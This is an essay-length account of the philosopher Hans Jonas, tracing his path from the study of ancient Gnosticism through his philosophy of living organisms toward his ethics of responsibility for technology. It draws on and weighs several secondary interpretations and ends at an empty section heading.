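# Hans Jonas: From the Study of Gnosticism to an Ethics of Responsibility for Technology

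## Hans Jonas and the three stages of his work

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-Jewish philosopher whose work moved from the history of ancient religion to the philosophy of biology and then to the ethics of technology. He first wrote a standard work on Gnosticism, the modern name for religious movements of the first centuries CE whose followers believed that a lower power made the world and that the true self is a stranger in it. He then developed a philosophy of biology, in which he argued that living things have purposes of their own. In his best-known book, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979; in English *The Imperative of Responsibility*, 1984), he tried to say what people owe to later generations now that technology can ruin the conditions of life on earth or remake human beings.

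### Life

Jonas grew up in Mönchengladbach in the Rhineland, the son of a textile manufacturer, and became a Zionist while still at school. In 1921 he went to Freiburg to study with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the close description of how things appear in experience). Husserl's seminar did not take beginners, so Jonas enrolled with a young instructor, Martin Heidegger. After some semesters in Berlin, partly in Jewish studies, he followed Heidegger to Marburg, where he befriended a fellow student, the future political theorist Hannah Arendt. He also studied there under the Protestant theologian Rudolf Bultmann. Kurt Rudolph, in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *JONAS, Hans*, traces Jonas's interest in the Gnostics to Bultmann's seminar on the Gospel of John. In 1928 Jonas completed his doctorate under Heidegger with a thesis on the concept of Gnosis, the saving knowledge that Gnostic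 movements promised.

The thesis was one chapter of a much larger study, which should have led to a university post. But Hitler's civil service law of 1933 barred Jews from such posts, and Jonas left for London, vowing to return only as a soldier in a conquering army. When the publisher of the larger study tried to withdraw, Bultmann threatened to resign as editor of the series, and the first volume came out in 1934 with a preface in his name. From London, Jonas moved to Jerusalem (in 1934 according to Rudolph, in 1935 according to the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Biographie*), where he taught at the Hebrew University.

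When Britain declared war on Germany in September 1939, Jonas wrote an appeal to Jewish men to join the fighting under a flag of their own. Neither the British nor the French authorities wanted such a force. In *Memoirs*, based on conversations taped in 1989, Jonas (2008) recalls that he was the only one of his circle to enlist when the British formed Palestinian volunteer units in 1940. At thirty-seven he was too old for the infantry, so he joined an anti-aircraft battery, which guarded the oil refineries at Haifa and later served on Cyprus. In September 1944 the British army merged its scattered Jewish units into the Jewish Brigade Group. Jonas fought with it in Italy and reached Germany in 1945.

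There he learned what had happened to his mother. The Nazis had sent his younger brother Georg to Dachau after the pogrom of November 1938, and she would not use her emigration certificate for Palestine while Georg was in the camp. At her insistence Jonas had the certificate reissued in Georg's name, and Georg got out in 1939. The Germans deported her to Lodz and murdered her at Auschwitz in 1942. VoegelinView's *The Coherence of Biography and Philosophy* quotes Jonas calling this "the great sorrow of my life".

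He did not settle in Germany again. He served another year as a soldier in the Israeli War of Independence, then accepted a fellowship at McGill University in Montreal in 1949 and moved to Carleton in Ottawa the next year. He was professor of philosophy at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1955 until he retired in 1976. He taught mainly religion and philosophy there, according to The New School's *Hans Jonas*.

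His public break with Heidegger came on 9 April 1964, at a Drew University conference on what Heidegger's thought could offer Protestant theology. *Heidegger's Children* (Wolin, 2001) reports that the organisers asked Jonas to give the opening address after Heidegger withdrew for health reasons, and that the audience gave Jonas a standing ovation. Many theologians then hoped that Heidegger's later writing about a "call" of Being, which people should heed with reverence, would give them a new language for speaking of God. Jonas told them that biblical faith rests on commandments about what is right, whereas a call of Being just happens to whoever hears it. Heidegger's thought, he said, did not "provide a norm by which to decide how to answer such calls". He argued that Hitler's rise had been such a call, and quoted Heidegger's own words from the 1930s, which named the Führer alone as German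 reality and its law.

The Drew address rests on the missing norm in Heidegger's philosophy, which a reader can look for in his books whatever he did in 1933. It would be a weak argument if it rested on his conduct alone, because a philosopher's bad conduct does not by itself refute the philosophy. Jonas's personal relationship with Heidegger stayed unsettled. In July 1969 Jonas wrote to Bultmann that he had "finally reconciled" with Heidegger, as Moore reports in his review of the letters, *Rudolf Bultmann, Hans Jonas*. In the *Memoirs*, Jonas is more bitter about their meeting, where he had hoped for a word of regret and got none.

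### Past, present and future

In her introduction to the *Memoirs*, Lore Jonas divides her husband's work into three phases, in which he turned first to the past, then to the present and finally to the future.

| Stage | Main books |
|---|---|
| History of religion | *Gnosis und spätantiker Geist* ("Gnosis and the Spirit of Late Antiquity"; volume 1, 1934; first half of volume 2, 1954; complete volume 2, 1993); *The Gnostic Religion* (1958) |
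| Philosophy of life | *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966; in German *Organismus und Freiheit*, 1973) |
| Ethics of technology | *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979; *The Imperative of Responsibility*, 1984); *Technik, Medizin und Ethik* (1985) |

The three stages overlapped in time. Jonas was writing about organisms in the 1940s, while the second volume on Gnosis was still unfinished, and he never completed its chapter on the philosopher Plotinus.

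### The Gnostic myth

Many scholars of the Gnostics had tried to trace which of their ideas came from Iran, which from Greece and which from Judaism. Jonas used Heidegger's analysis of human existence to ask what experience of the world would lead people to tell such myths. Names and episodes vary a good deal from text to text, but the myth he drew from them runs roughly as follows.

In Gnostic myth, the true God is alien to this world and neither made it nor governs it. A break in the original unity of the divine gives rise to a lower power, which makes the material world and rules it together with the archons (Greek for "rulers"), who hold the heavenly spheres around the earth. Human beings owe their bodies and souls to these powers, but inside them lies a spark of the divine light, the *pneuma* or spirit, which has sunk into the world and forgotten where it came from. In a passage that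 Wolin quotes, Jonas compares man to an onion whose layers repeat those of the cosmos in reverse, so that the divine, outermost in the universe, is innermost in us. Because the world keeps the spark ignorant of the way out, a messenger comes down from the light, outwits the archons and wakes it with a call. The message is the gnosis, knowledge of what the spirit is, where it came from and how it can return.

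Gnostic systems differ on where the darkness came from. In the type Jonas called Syrian-Egyptian, it arises within the godhead through a kind of inner tragedy, while in the Iranian type light and darkness are opposed from the beginning. The religion of Mani, which Jonas ranked among the major religions of mankind because it spread so widely, belongs to the Iranian type, as Rudolph explains in Encyclopaedia Iranica.

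Many historians now doubt that Gnosticism was a single movement. The encyclopedia article *Jonas, Hans* (Wiese, 2005) cites Michael Williams's argument that the idea of one Gnostic religion is a misleading construct.

Three terms that Jonas's later argument depends on are easiest to explain from this myth. **Dualism** is any view that splits the self or mind from the natural world as two unlike kinds of being. Its opposite, monism, holds that reality is at bottom one. Gnostic dualism is hostile to the world, which it sees as a prison for the good spirit. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes divided thinking substance from extended matter, and had to class animals as matter, as if they were machines. He did not regard matter as evil, but in his view the mind belongs to nature no more than the Gnostic spark does.

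**Nihilism** is the view that nothing in the world gives human beings a norm or a reason to care. A Gnostic is a nihilist only about the world, because he believes there is a God beyond it to return to. He sees the world's laws as a jailer's laws, and may conclude either that he should renounce the world or that he may break every rule in it.

**Existentialism**, a philosophy Jonas associated above all with Heidegger, starts from the individual's situation. A person finds himself in a world he did not choose, knows that he will die, and has to decide how to live without being able to derive the answer from human nature or the order of the cosmos. To live "authentically" is to face this situation honestly. Jonas had used Heidegger's concepts to interpret the Gnostics, and after the war he came to suspect that the concepts fitted so well because existentialism was itself related to Gnosticism.

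### From the Gnostics to the organism

The second stage began in the army. Cut off from libraries, Jonas wrote Lore what he called "didactic letters" in 1944 and 1945, alongside the love letters, and asked what the existence of organisms means for our picture of reality. She sent him Darwin and whatever other scientific authors she could find in Palestine. Wolin quotes his later explanation that a soldier's fear of mutilation had made the body central to his thinking. The philosophy he had learned in the 1920s dealt little with the body or hunger.

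Wiese traces Jonas's defence of the value of life to his confrontation with Nazi inhumanity. This is plausible as an account of his motives, though news of his mother's murder cannot have started the project, because he wrote the letters on the organism before the news reached him. It may have made the project more urgent.

Jonas wanted to recover some form of **teleology**, which means explanation by ends or purposes, or the thesis that nature contains real purposes. Saying that a heart beats because its muscle cells contract gives a cause, while saying that it beats in order to move the blood gives an end. Aristotle thought that explanations by ends describe how nature is. A modern biologist will usually treat them as shorthand for what natural selection has preserved, and Jonas agreed that Darwin's theory had driven purpose out of nature and left it only in the human mind. He thought this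 was a mistake about life, because an organism, unlike a stone, has a stake in its own continued existence.

Jonas himself linked his philosophy of the organism to his Gnosis studies. Sariel (2023), in *Jonasian Gnosticism*, quotes the outline of a seminar that Jonas proposed to the Hebrew University in 1947. In it, Jonas presented the organism as the place where inwardness and outward matter meet as two sides of one reality, and so as a test for the question of dualism and monism. If a living body is already both, then Gnostic and Cartesian dualism divide what is really one. According to Moore, Jonas told Bultmann in 1952 that all his theoretical work aimed at an ontology (an account of what there is) in which life, and therefore man, has a place in nature.

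### From the organism to ethics

The idea behind the third stage is also older than the book. In letters exchanged after his 1961 Harvard lecture on immortality, Jonas told Bultmann he was convinced that ethics must rest on ontology, and that how human beings ought to behave follows from the nature of the whole to which they belong. Moore prints the passage. Jonas took this step despite knowing the objection, which most modern philosophers would raise, that no statement of what is the case can establish what ought to be.

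By the 1970s, Jonas argued, human action reached far enough to endanger the existence of later generations. He proposed a new rule that makes the survival of genuinely human life a condition on everything else we do. He wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German, for the first time in decades, because he was past seventy and could say what he meant faster in his mother tongue. It appeared in 1979, a few years after the oil crisis and the Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth*, and became a best seller. Wolin puts sales of the German edition at 200,000 by 2001. The German Greens took up the book, industrialists invited Jonas onto panels, and in 1987 he received the Peace Prize of the German book trade. In the United States, where he had lived for a quarter of a century, few philosophers outside a small circle took much notice.

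Jonas kept theology out of the book because he wanted an ethic that would bind people of any faith or none. He set out his own theology in *The Concept of God after Auschwitz* (1987), where he imagined a God who gave up all power in creating the world and left his own fate in human hands. Wiese thinks the ethics cannot be understood apart from this belief. That may be true of Jonas's motives, but if his arguments also depended on the belief, the book would fail by its own standard, because an unbeliever would have no reason to accept its conclusion.

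### One argument or three subjects

Bruneault (2010), in *Fondement d'une éthique pour la civilisation technologique*, argues that a single theme, dualism, unites Jonas's work. On this reading, Jonas found the split between self and world in the Gnostics, traced it into modern philosophy, tried to overcome it in his philosophy of the organism and then drew the moral consequence. Bruneault also notes that readers' opinions of Jonas tend to vary with the direction in which they read his work. Those who start from the late ethics and look back for its origins, Wolin among them, are mostly wary of him. They dwell on his claim that nature has purposes, his appeal to fear and his doubts about democracy.

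Jonas dismissed the Gnosticism book as "a journeyman's project" (quoted in VoegelinView) and wanted any discussion of his philosophy to begin with the biology, the second stage of his work. If the case for purpose in living things can stand by itself, the ethics does not depend on there ever having been a single Gnostic religion, and the historians' doubts weaken only the account of how Jonas arrived at his ethics. But the ethics then depends much more on the biology, which has to show that organisms really have ends and that those ends can put human beings under an obligation, including to people who do not exist yet.

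How did Jonas go from studying the Gnostics, who rejected the world, to writing an ethics for people with the power to destroy it, and is the argument that led him there sound?

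## Ancient Gnosticism and modern nihilism in Jonas's account

Jonas connected the Gnostics to his own philosophy in one essay of about twenty pages, "Gnosticism and Modern Nihilism". It appeared in the American journal *Social Research* in 1952, and Jonas (1963) lists a German version from 1960 in the foreword to a German collection of his papers. He reused the essay twice under the title "Gnosticism, Existentialism, and Nihilism", as the epilogue to the second edition of *The Gnostic Religion* and as a chapter of *The Phenomenon of Life*. It therefore belongs to both the first and second stages of his work, and scholars who ask how the Gnostics relate to his ethics repeatedly return to it.

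The essay begins with a puzzle about Jonas's own method. As a young scholar he had read the Gnostics with Heidegger's concepts, which fitted so well that he took this as proof that they held for human existence everywhere. He compares himself to a man who thinks his key opens every door, finds that it opens the first lock he tries, and only later asks whether he happened on the one lock that suited it. If so, existentialism describes human existence in one historical situation, and a similar situation must have existed in late antiquity. Jonas therefore reverses his method and interprets existentialism through the Gnostics.

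Jonas admits that the comparison is circular. Herskowitz (2021), in *Reading Heidegger against the Grain*, points out that Jonas had already described the Gnostics in Heidegger's vocabulary, so a resemblance between them and Heidegger is unsurprising. The comparison is informative only where the resemblance appears in the Gnostics' own words, or where the two sides differ in a way that does not come from Heidegger's concepts. Jonas's essay has a fairly good example of each.

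An existentialist could also use the comparison against Jonas. If two cultures some fifteen centuries apart, one with modern physics and one without, both came to feel that human beings are strangers in the world, this may be because human beings are strangers in it, and people in other ages hid this from themselves. History alone cannot rule this out, so Jonas also needs an argument that the modern picture of nature is wrong. He offers one near the end of the essay.

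### Pascal and the silence of nature

Jonas dates the modern situation from the seventeenth century and first cites Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and religious writer. Pascal was frightened by the infinite spaces of the new astronomy, of which he was ignorant and which "know me not". Jonas considers these last words the most important. He thinks people can get used to being small, but are isolated by living in a universe that is indifferent to everything they care about.

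Pascal also called man a thinking reed. Nature can crush him without knowing it, but he knows what is happening to him. An ancient Stoic would have agreed that reason raises human beings above other things, and would have added that the same reason orders the heavens, so thinking joins us to the whole. After Descartes, thinking instead separates us from nature.

Modern science stopped explaining nature in terms of purposes. If nature has no purposes, it cannot support ours, and nobody can learn what is good by studying how things are ordered. People have to create values by an act of will instead. Jonas regards this as the point at which the nihilism that Friedrich Nietzsche diagnosed in nineteenth-century Europe became explicit.

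Pascal believed in God, but his God does not show himself in the creation, whose size is evidence only of power. Jonas argues that when later generations lost this belief, they were left with a world in which they saw only power, and with an idea of man as a being of will. The only relation left to such a world is mastery. Jonas makes this last point in passing, but it is the closest the essay comes to his later writing on technology.

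Physicists do not appeal to ends, but it does not follow that nature has none. They may only have chosen questions for which ends are irrelevant. Jonas knows this, and at the end of the essay he calls indifferent nature an abstraction of physical science. In the pages on Pascal he describes what people came to believe about nature, and that belief is enough to explain how nihilism arose.

### What has no nature has no norm

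Jonas finds the same estrangement in the Gnostics, although they had no modern physics. He argues that people feel it whenever they lose the idea of a universe to which they are related, whatever the cause. The Greek word *kosmos* means order, and for Plato and the Stoics the regular movement of the stars was the best evidence of reason in the world. The Gnostics did not deny this order, but they saw the cosmos as a prison and took the regularity of the stars as proof of its strictness.

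Jonas also gives a social reason for this. The citizen of a Greek city belonged to a whole that he helped to govern, and philosophers extended this idea to the universe, of which every person was a part. The kingdoms that followed Alexander's conquests asked for no such loyalty. In a passage of *The Gnostic Religion* that Sariel quotes, Jonas writes that the individual now detached himself from the state and became a "private person", which the Greek world had hardly known before. Someone with no real part in the city or the empire has little reason to be moved by the thought of being part of the cosmos.

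This left the Gnostics with a God who stands wholly outside the world and gives no law for it. Jonas argues that, as far as conduct is concerned, such a God is hardly different from no God. He compares this with the argument of Jean-Paul Sartre, the French existentialist, that since the world contains no sign of what to do, everything is permitted and human beings have to make their own values. Sariel describes the relation as a constant ratio, in which the Gnostics react to God's hiddenness as the moderns react to his non-existence.

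The parallel with Heidegger concerns human nature. In his "Letter on Humanism" (1947) Heidegger rejected the definition of man as the rational animal, because he thought that classing man with the animals ranks him too low. Jonas thinks this plays on a word, since the Greek for "animal" covered every living being, including the gods. He is more interested in Heidegger's refusal to give man any fixed nature. "That which has no nature has no norm", he writes. We can call an oak stunted because there is something an oak normally grows into, and for Jonas a norm of this kind needs an order of natures in which the thing has its place. The Gnostics said that the soul belongs to the cosmic order and must obey its laws, whereas the spirit comes from elsewhere and is free of them. Heidegger's human being, who has no given essence and projects himself into his possibilities, is in the same position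 as the Gnostic spirit.

Parts of Jonas's account are open to criticism. Reports of Gnostics who broke the moral law on principle come largely from their opponents in the Church, and according to Sariel, Michael Williams thinks the evidence refutes the division of Gnostic ethics into asceticism and libertinism. If Williams is right, the parallel with Sartre holds for what a Gnostic myth would allow but tells us little about how Gnostics lived. Jonas also says that he is discussing *Being and Time* (1927) and that the later Heidegger is no existentialist, yet he draws on the "Letter on Humanism", which, as Herskowitz notes, is a later work.

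The slogan assumes that a norm can come only from a thing's nature or from its place in a whole. Immanuel Kant held instead that reason gives the moral law to itself, without asking what nature intends. In *Um olhar retrospectivo*, the Portuguese translation of a lecture he gave in Stockholm in 1973, Jonas (2024) recalls that Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, which begins with the claim that only a good will is good without limitation, was one of the decisive books of his last school years. Yet his 1952 essay contains no argument against Kant. A Kantian can accept the history of how people stopped seeing nature as a source of norms and deny that morality lost anything by it.

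### Thrownness and the missing present

Jonas's best evidence that Heidegger and the Gnostics resemble each other is their shared use of the word "thrown". A formula from the school of Valentinus, a second-century Christian Gnostic teacher, lists what a person must know to be free: who we were and what we have become, where we were and into what we have been thrown, where we are hurrying and from what we are redeemed, what birth is and what rebirth is. Heidegger calls our being in a world we did not choose "thrownness" (*Geworfenheit*).

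The image of life thrown into the world and the soul thrown into the body is common in the scriptures of the Mandaeans, a baptising sect of Mesopotamia. Jonas first read them in Mark Lidzbarski's German translation for a seminar in 1925 or 1926, in which Bultmann had asked him to report on the knowledge of God in the Gospel of John. So he had read Gnostic texts before *Being and Time* appeared, though by then he had been attending Heidegger's lectures for years. He calls the term "thrown" originally Gnostic but does not show that Heidegger took it from there. For his purpose it is enough that the word appears in the ancient texts, because this means no modern interpreter introduced it.

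The Valentinian formula has a past (where we come from) and a future (where we are hurrying). It has no present except the instant in which a person gains the knowledge. Jonas had noticed something similar in Heidegger when *Being and Time* came out. Heidegger describes existence through a set of basic concepts, and each of them has to do with time, so Jonas sorted them by tense, in the manner of the tables of categories that philosophers since Aristotle have drawn up. The result was roughly this:

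| Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Having been thrown; the bare fact of one's situation; guilt | In authentic existence, only the "moment" of decision. In inauthentic existence, "fallenness": idle talk, curiosity, doing what everyone does | Being ahead of oneself; anticipation of death; care; resolve |

In Heidegger's scheme, the authentic present is a moment of decision that gets all its content from the past and the future. In that moment, a person takes up the past he was thrown into and carries it toward the death he anticipates. A person who stays in the present for its own sake falls away from himself.

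Jonas traces the gap in the table to Heidegger's view of nature. Heidegger treats things first of all as tools for our projects, and he gives a reduced kind of being to things we merely look at, including nature as such. Looking at the things around us might otherwise give us a present. The Greeks valued contemplation highly because they believed that in looking at things the mind touched something eternal, in which a person can rest. If there is nothing eternal to see, and if values are projects of the will, then values always lie ahead of us and the present is empty. Jonas concludes that the gap and the loss of values have one cause.

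This reading is contestable. Ernst Cassirer, the leading neo-Kantian philosopher in Heidegger's Germany, took the opposite view. In a remark that Herskowitz sets against Jonas, Cassirer traces all temporality in *Being and Time* to the "present moment", taken in a religious sense. Jonas had partly answered this in advance by conceding that Heidegger says a great deal about the moment and denying only that one can live in it. The sorting of Heidegger's concepts by tense is also partly Jonas's own, since he puts care under the future, while Heidegger meant it to cover all three tenses together. Still, Heidegger links the part of care that he assigns to the present with falling, so Jonas's table seems to hold on this point.

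### Hostile nature and indifferent nature

Jonas also insists on a difference between Gnosticism and modern nihilism, which matters more for his later philosophy than the similarities. The Gnostic faces a hostile nature, while the modern person faces an indifferent one, and Jonas thinks that only the modern case is a complete void.

Jonas considers modern nihilism more desperate than anything in the ancient myths because modern nature "does not care, one way or the other," which for him is the real abyss. The Gnostic is a prisoner in the world, but he has an origin and an aim, and he knows which way is out. Because his enemy has something like a will, he can still understand the world in human terms. Even his contempt for the world's laws tells him what to do, if only by opposition. An indifferent nature gives him no such guidance, not even a reason to resist it.

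Jonas then argues that the modern position is not only worse but incoherent. Gnostic dualism was fantastic but consistent, because a self that comes from elsewhere can be at odds with a world made by an evil power. Existentialists no longer believe in an elsewhere, yet they still describe human beings as "thrown" into the world. If there was a throw, Jonas asks, who threw, and from where? Without a beyond, one can say only that nature "threw up" human beings, as it threw up everything else. But then a blind and uncaring nature has produced a being that sees and that cares whether and how it exists. He concludes that our description of nature as a whole must take the existence of such a being into account.

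If Jonas means that an effect can contain nothing its cause lacked, he is probably wrong, because causes often produce things that do not resemble them. No single water molecule is wet, and biologists explain eyes by natural selection, which sees nothing. On a more modest reading, he means that a description of nature that leaves caring out is incomplete, because human beings are part of nature and they care. This is hard to deny, but it supports much less than he wants, because a universe may contain creatures that care and still be indifferent to what they care about. To show that nature supports human values, he would also have to show that caring has some basis in nature well below the human level and is not a late accident, which the essay does not attempt.

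Heidegger would probably have rejected the charge of dualism. He had described human existence as "being-in-the-world" to get rid of Descartes's separate mind, and his term "thrownness" did not imply that someone had thrown us. Jonas's complaint is still partly right, because the world in which Heidegger's human being is at home consists of tools, tasks and other people, and nature appears in it as material or as something merely there. Herskowitz says Jonas reads Heidegger against the grain, because he finds in Heidegger the same reduction of nature to what can be measured and used that Heidegger himself attacked in modern science.

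### The third road

At the end, Jonas presents two bad options. One is to leave the split as it is, with an isolated self facing a meaningless nature. The other is a monistic naturalism that closes the split by treating human beings as nothing more than the nature physics describes. This would remove the loneliness, but Jonas says it would also remove the idea of man as man, since caring, deciding and being responsible would have no place in the description. He leaves it to philosophy to find out whether there is a third road that avoids the split and still saves "enough of the dualistic insight" to uphold the humanity of man.

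Jonas seems to use "dualistic insight" to mean that some beings have an inwardness that no account of matter in motion captures. Dualists recognized this but wrongly concluded that inwardness must come from outside nature.

Jonas had already answered this question in his seminar outline of 1947, though he made it sound open. His answer was the organism. Sariel calls this position "integral monism" and connects it with a history of ideas that Jonas worked out in his biological writings. In this history, people at first took everything to be alive, and dualism then divided the world into spirit and dead matter. Modern thinkers kept only one half, with materialists reducing mind to matter and idealists reducing matter to mind. The third road would be a monism that accounts for both mind and matter, which is why Jonas turned to the living body.

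Franzini Tibaldeo treats the 1952 essay as a turning point in Jonas's thinking and links it to Jonas's exchange with Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the Austrian biologist who founded general systems theory. This early exchange with a biologist fits Jonas's move toward the philosophy of biology.

### What Gnosis contributes to the ethics

Jonas's later ethics requires that nature have some claim on us, which a Gnostic would deny. The historian Benjamin Lazier argues in *God Interrupted* (2008) that Jonas wanted to defeat the Gnostic threat and had to revive it first. Cahana (2018), in *A Gnostic Critic of Modernity*, denies that Jonas tried to overcome Gnosticism at all. In his view, Jonas kept using it, including the texts found near Nag Hammadi in Egypt in 1945, as a source of ideas for healing modern culture. He thinks Jonas drew on it even in old age, against the nihilism of modern science.

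The epilogue counts against Lazier on one point. Gnosticism could be a threat only if it were still a live possibility, and Jonas says that modern people are in a different and worse position than the Gnostics were. In a 1965 reply to the historian Gilles Quispel, he wrote that anything that deserves the name Gnosticism must have a fallen god, an ignorant creator and an alien soul. Heidegger's philosophy has none of these. Herskowitz cites the reply against Lazier and concludes that Jonas hoped neither to defeat Gnosticism nor to revive it.

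Herskowitz argues that Jonas's target all along was seventeenth-century science. On his reading, Jonas saw existentialism as a reaction to the new picture of the universe, and this picture had destroyed the ideas that once made Gnosticism possible. Jonas's essay supports him, since it discusses Pascal and the Copernican universe before the Gnostics and attributes the depreciation of nature in *Being and Time* to physical science. So does another chapter of *The Phenomenon of Life*, which counts Darwin's theory among the ancestors of existentialism because that theory took away the fixed essences of species, including man's. Jonas thus differs sharply from the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, for whom the modern age was the "second overcoming of Gnosticism". Blumenberg admired Francis Bacon's programme of mastering nature, which Jonas saw as the start of the trouble.

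This reading underrates the history behind modern dualism. In a 1938 lecture in memory of Husserl, which Sariel quotes, Jonas said that the gulf between self and world was foreign to the Greeks, and that the unworldly self was first discovered in Christianity, under Gnostic influence. In his biological writings he called Gnosticism both the origin and the peak of dualism. If so, the Gnostics not only offer a parallel to modern nihilism but also helped create the idea of a self that does not belong to nature, which was already available when science emptied nature of purposes.

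The same evidence bears on Sariel's claim that Jonas saw Gnosticism as a single episode, which began with the upheaval after Alexander and then ended. In a 1977 letter to Jonas, Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, wrote that he saw Gnosis as a structure that keeps recurring in religious thought, whereas Jonas saw it as a unique event to which other things may be parallel. Scholem's description of Jonas's view fits the epilogue, where Jonas says he knows of only one such situation in Western history before the modern one. But the 1938 lecture suggests that the episode left something behind when it ended.

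Fabio Fossa, another recent interpreter, argues that the essay is mainly about how the two movements differ, and that Jonas did not regard the Gnostics as nihilists. Herskowitz accepts the first point and disputes the second. Jonas speaks of gnostic nihilism more than once, which supports Herskowitz. But the disagreement is partly about the word "nihilist", since the Gnostics were nihilists about the world but not about the God beyond it. Fossa's reading has the advantage of explaining why Gnosticism could be useful to Jonas, as an example of people who felt homeless in nature and still had something to live for.

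Jonas's account of his work in the Stockholm lecture fits none of these theses perfectly. He traced it to a conviction, formed before university, that no one can study philosophy without also studying religion, and he said he had combined the two all his life. He put much of the rest down to chance, above all that Heidegger and Bultmann were both teaching at Marburg. He told the specialists that he had always been something of a foreigner among them, and that people of his own dislocated century could feel a sympathy for Gnosticism that had been impossible in the nineteenth. This gives Cahana some support, because Jonas clearly thought the Gnostics still had something to teach a philosopher, but it does not show that he took his remedies from them. Jonas also warned his audience that memory edits the past. Evidence from the time is more reliable, and *The Gnostic Myth as a Gambit in German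 Intellectual Tradition* finds the problem of dualism already present in his 1934 book.

Two passages could largely settle the matter. If the "dualistic insight" in the last sentence of the epilogue is something only the Gnostics had seen, Cahana is right about the remedy as well as the diagnosis. But the essay also credits Pascal and Descartes with the thought that mind is not merely part of matter, so the sentence does not need a Gnostic source. The myth in *The Concept of God after Auschwitz* is Cahana's likeliest support, since a God who suffers the fate of the world has Gnostic parallels. Even there, as Sariel observes, Jonas's God has put himself into every existing thing, which is the opposite of a divine spark that escapes the world.

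The other passage is in the opening chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, where Jonas describes the present as a nihilism in which "near-omnipotence is paired with near-emptiness". He blames modern science for removing value first from nature and then from man. He does not mention the Gnostics here but returns to his 1952 pages on Pascal, except that the passing remark about mastery is now the main subject, because people who could find no norm in nature had by then acquired the means to destroy it.

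## Purpose in living things

Jonas set out his third road in *The Phenomenon of Life*, which, as VoegelinView reports, he considered his most important book. He had first written a continuous treatise, *Organism and Freedom*, but American publishers rejected it, and he reworked parts of it into the essays of the 1966 book. The treatise was not published until 2016. In both he argued that every living thing, down to the single cell, has an end of its own, which is to go on living. He meant this literally, not as a convenient way of talking about complicated chemistry.

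### Metabolism and needful freedom

Jonas started from metabolism, the constant exchange of matter between a living body and its surroundings. He rejected Descartes's view of the body as a machine, arguing that food is more than fuel. An engine that burns petrol stays as it was, apart from wear, whereas food becomes part of the animal that eats it. As *A Greater Freedom* (2013) explains, an organism both carries out its metabolism and is produced by it, because it uses what it takes in to build the parts that do the taking in.

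Farrell (2010), in *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, uses a series of comparisons to explain what, for Jonas, makes a cat the same cat after it has exchanged most of its matter in three years. A particle remains the same particle if its path through space and time has no gaps, and a rock is a bundle of such paths. Neither has to do anything to remain what it is. An old wooden ship is a harder case because carpenters may eventually replace every plank. But the ship needs new planks only when the old ones fail, people replace them for their own purposes, and it counts as the same ship because those people remember it as the same. An organism has to replace its matter all the time, and does so itself.

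An organism's identity therefore lies in its form, the organization that lasts while matter passes through it. Jonas held that this form is the organism's essence and its matter an accident. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, stresses that this reverses the relation found in lifeless things, whose matter lasts and whose form is an accident.

Jonas called this condition **needful freedom**. An organism is free in that it does not depend on any particular atoms, but it must always find new ones. "Its 'can' is a 'must'", he wrote. A car that runs out of fuel can be refilled years later, but an animal whose metabolism stops is dead. Because an organism must keep itself alive and can fail, Jonas concluded that its existence matters to it. Heidegger had described human beings as concerned about their own being, and Jonas extended this concern to everything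 alive. He also thought that an account of an organism's past causes would leave something out, because the organism is always working toward its next moment.

The contrast with the car is a little too sharp. Jonas himself noted that some seeds and spores go dormant and later resume their life, and a dormant seed is rather like a car in a garage. Exchange of matter is also not enough to define life, because a candle flame keeps its shape while matter streams through it. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, uses recent theoretical biology to distinguish a flame from a cell. A flame melts the wax that feeds it but does not provide the candle, whereas a cell helps to sustain the conditions it depends on by maintaining its membrane, finding energy and removing waste. Self-maintenance of this kind is probably a better definition than exchange of matter alone, and Jonas could have accepted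 it, since he too thought that organisms make themselves.

Marcos criticizes Jonas for using the word "freedom" so widely and for leaving out reproduction. The first criticism is fair if a reader takes "freedom" to mean choice, since in a bacterium it means only independence from particular atoms. The neglect of reproduction seems more serious, because a Pacific salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies does not behave as if its own survival were its only goal.

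### From plant to image-maker

A plant's roots and leaves touch its food, so little separates needing food from getting it. An animal's food is usually somewhere else, and Jonas derived the main features of animal life from this gap. The animal has to perceive its prey at a distance, move toward it, and keep going until it catches it. Emotion sustains such effort, with appetite driving the chase and fear driving flight. Animals have more freedom than plants but also more ways to fail, and Di Paolo points out in *"The Phenomenon of Life", by Hans Jonas*, a review of the book, that Jonas doubted whether animal life was a gain.

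Jonas gave sight a special place among the senses. It presents many things at once and at a distance, and we can look at a thing without touching it or being changed by it. He thought objectivity, and eventually theory, began with sight. Human beings went further when they learned to make images. Someone who draws an antelope has separated its appearance from the animal and can bring it to mind when no antelope is near. The drawing can also be like or unlike the animal, so image-making introduces truth and falsehood. People eventually make an image of themselves and judge their lives by it, which is why Jonas thought only human beings can be happy or unhappy. According to *Evolution and the meaning of being* (Vogel, 2017), Jonas regarded the tool, the image and the grave as early signs of physics, art and metaphysics.

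Di Paolo objects that looking is less passive than Jonas believed, since the eye has to scan and focus even to see a still picture, but this does little harm to Jonas's argument. Di Paolo also raises a question that is harder to answer, which is why an animal should value its young or its particular way of life. Metabolism may explain why staying alive has value for an organism, but it does not obviously explain these other values. Jonas never settled whether they all derive from metabolism. If they do not, there must be some other source of purposes in nature.

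### The disembodied mathematician

A sceptic can accept all these descriptions and still say that Jonas has only described chemistry in human terms. Jonas addressed this objection in his essay "Is God a Mathematician?". Iacoviello (2026), in *The Development of Modern Science and the Dawn of the Existential Angst*, explains that Jonas was answering the British physicist James Jeans, who had said that, in the light of modern science, God appears to be a mathematician.

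Jonas imagined a god who knows every particle and every law of physics but has no body. Where we see a cat, this god sees a region that particles enter and leave, and a pattern that lasts for some years. He can fully explain each event in the region by earlier events, many of them outside it. Nothing he knows requires him to treat the pattern as one thing, let alone a hungry one, so he regards its unity as a fiction. Jonas said we know better because we are living bodies and "happen to have inside knowledge". He concluded that the god misses what life is, and that physics alone cannot fully account for nature.

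Jonas probably underestimated the god in his thought experiment. A being who knew every particle could also notice that some patterns maintain themselves and others do not. Sachs argues that biologists can now describe both this difference and needful freedom without referring to inner experience. It is much harder to see how the god could discover what hunger feels like. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that physics leaves out feeling, but weaker evidence that it leaves out organisms.

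### What the inference needs
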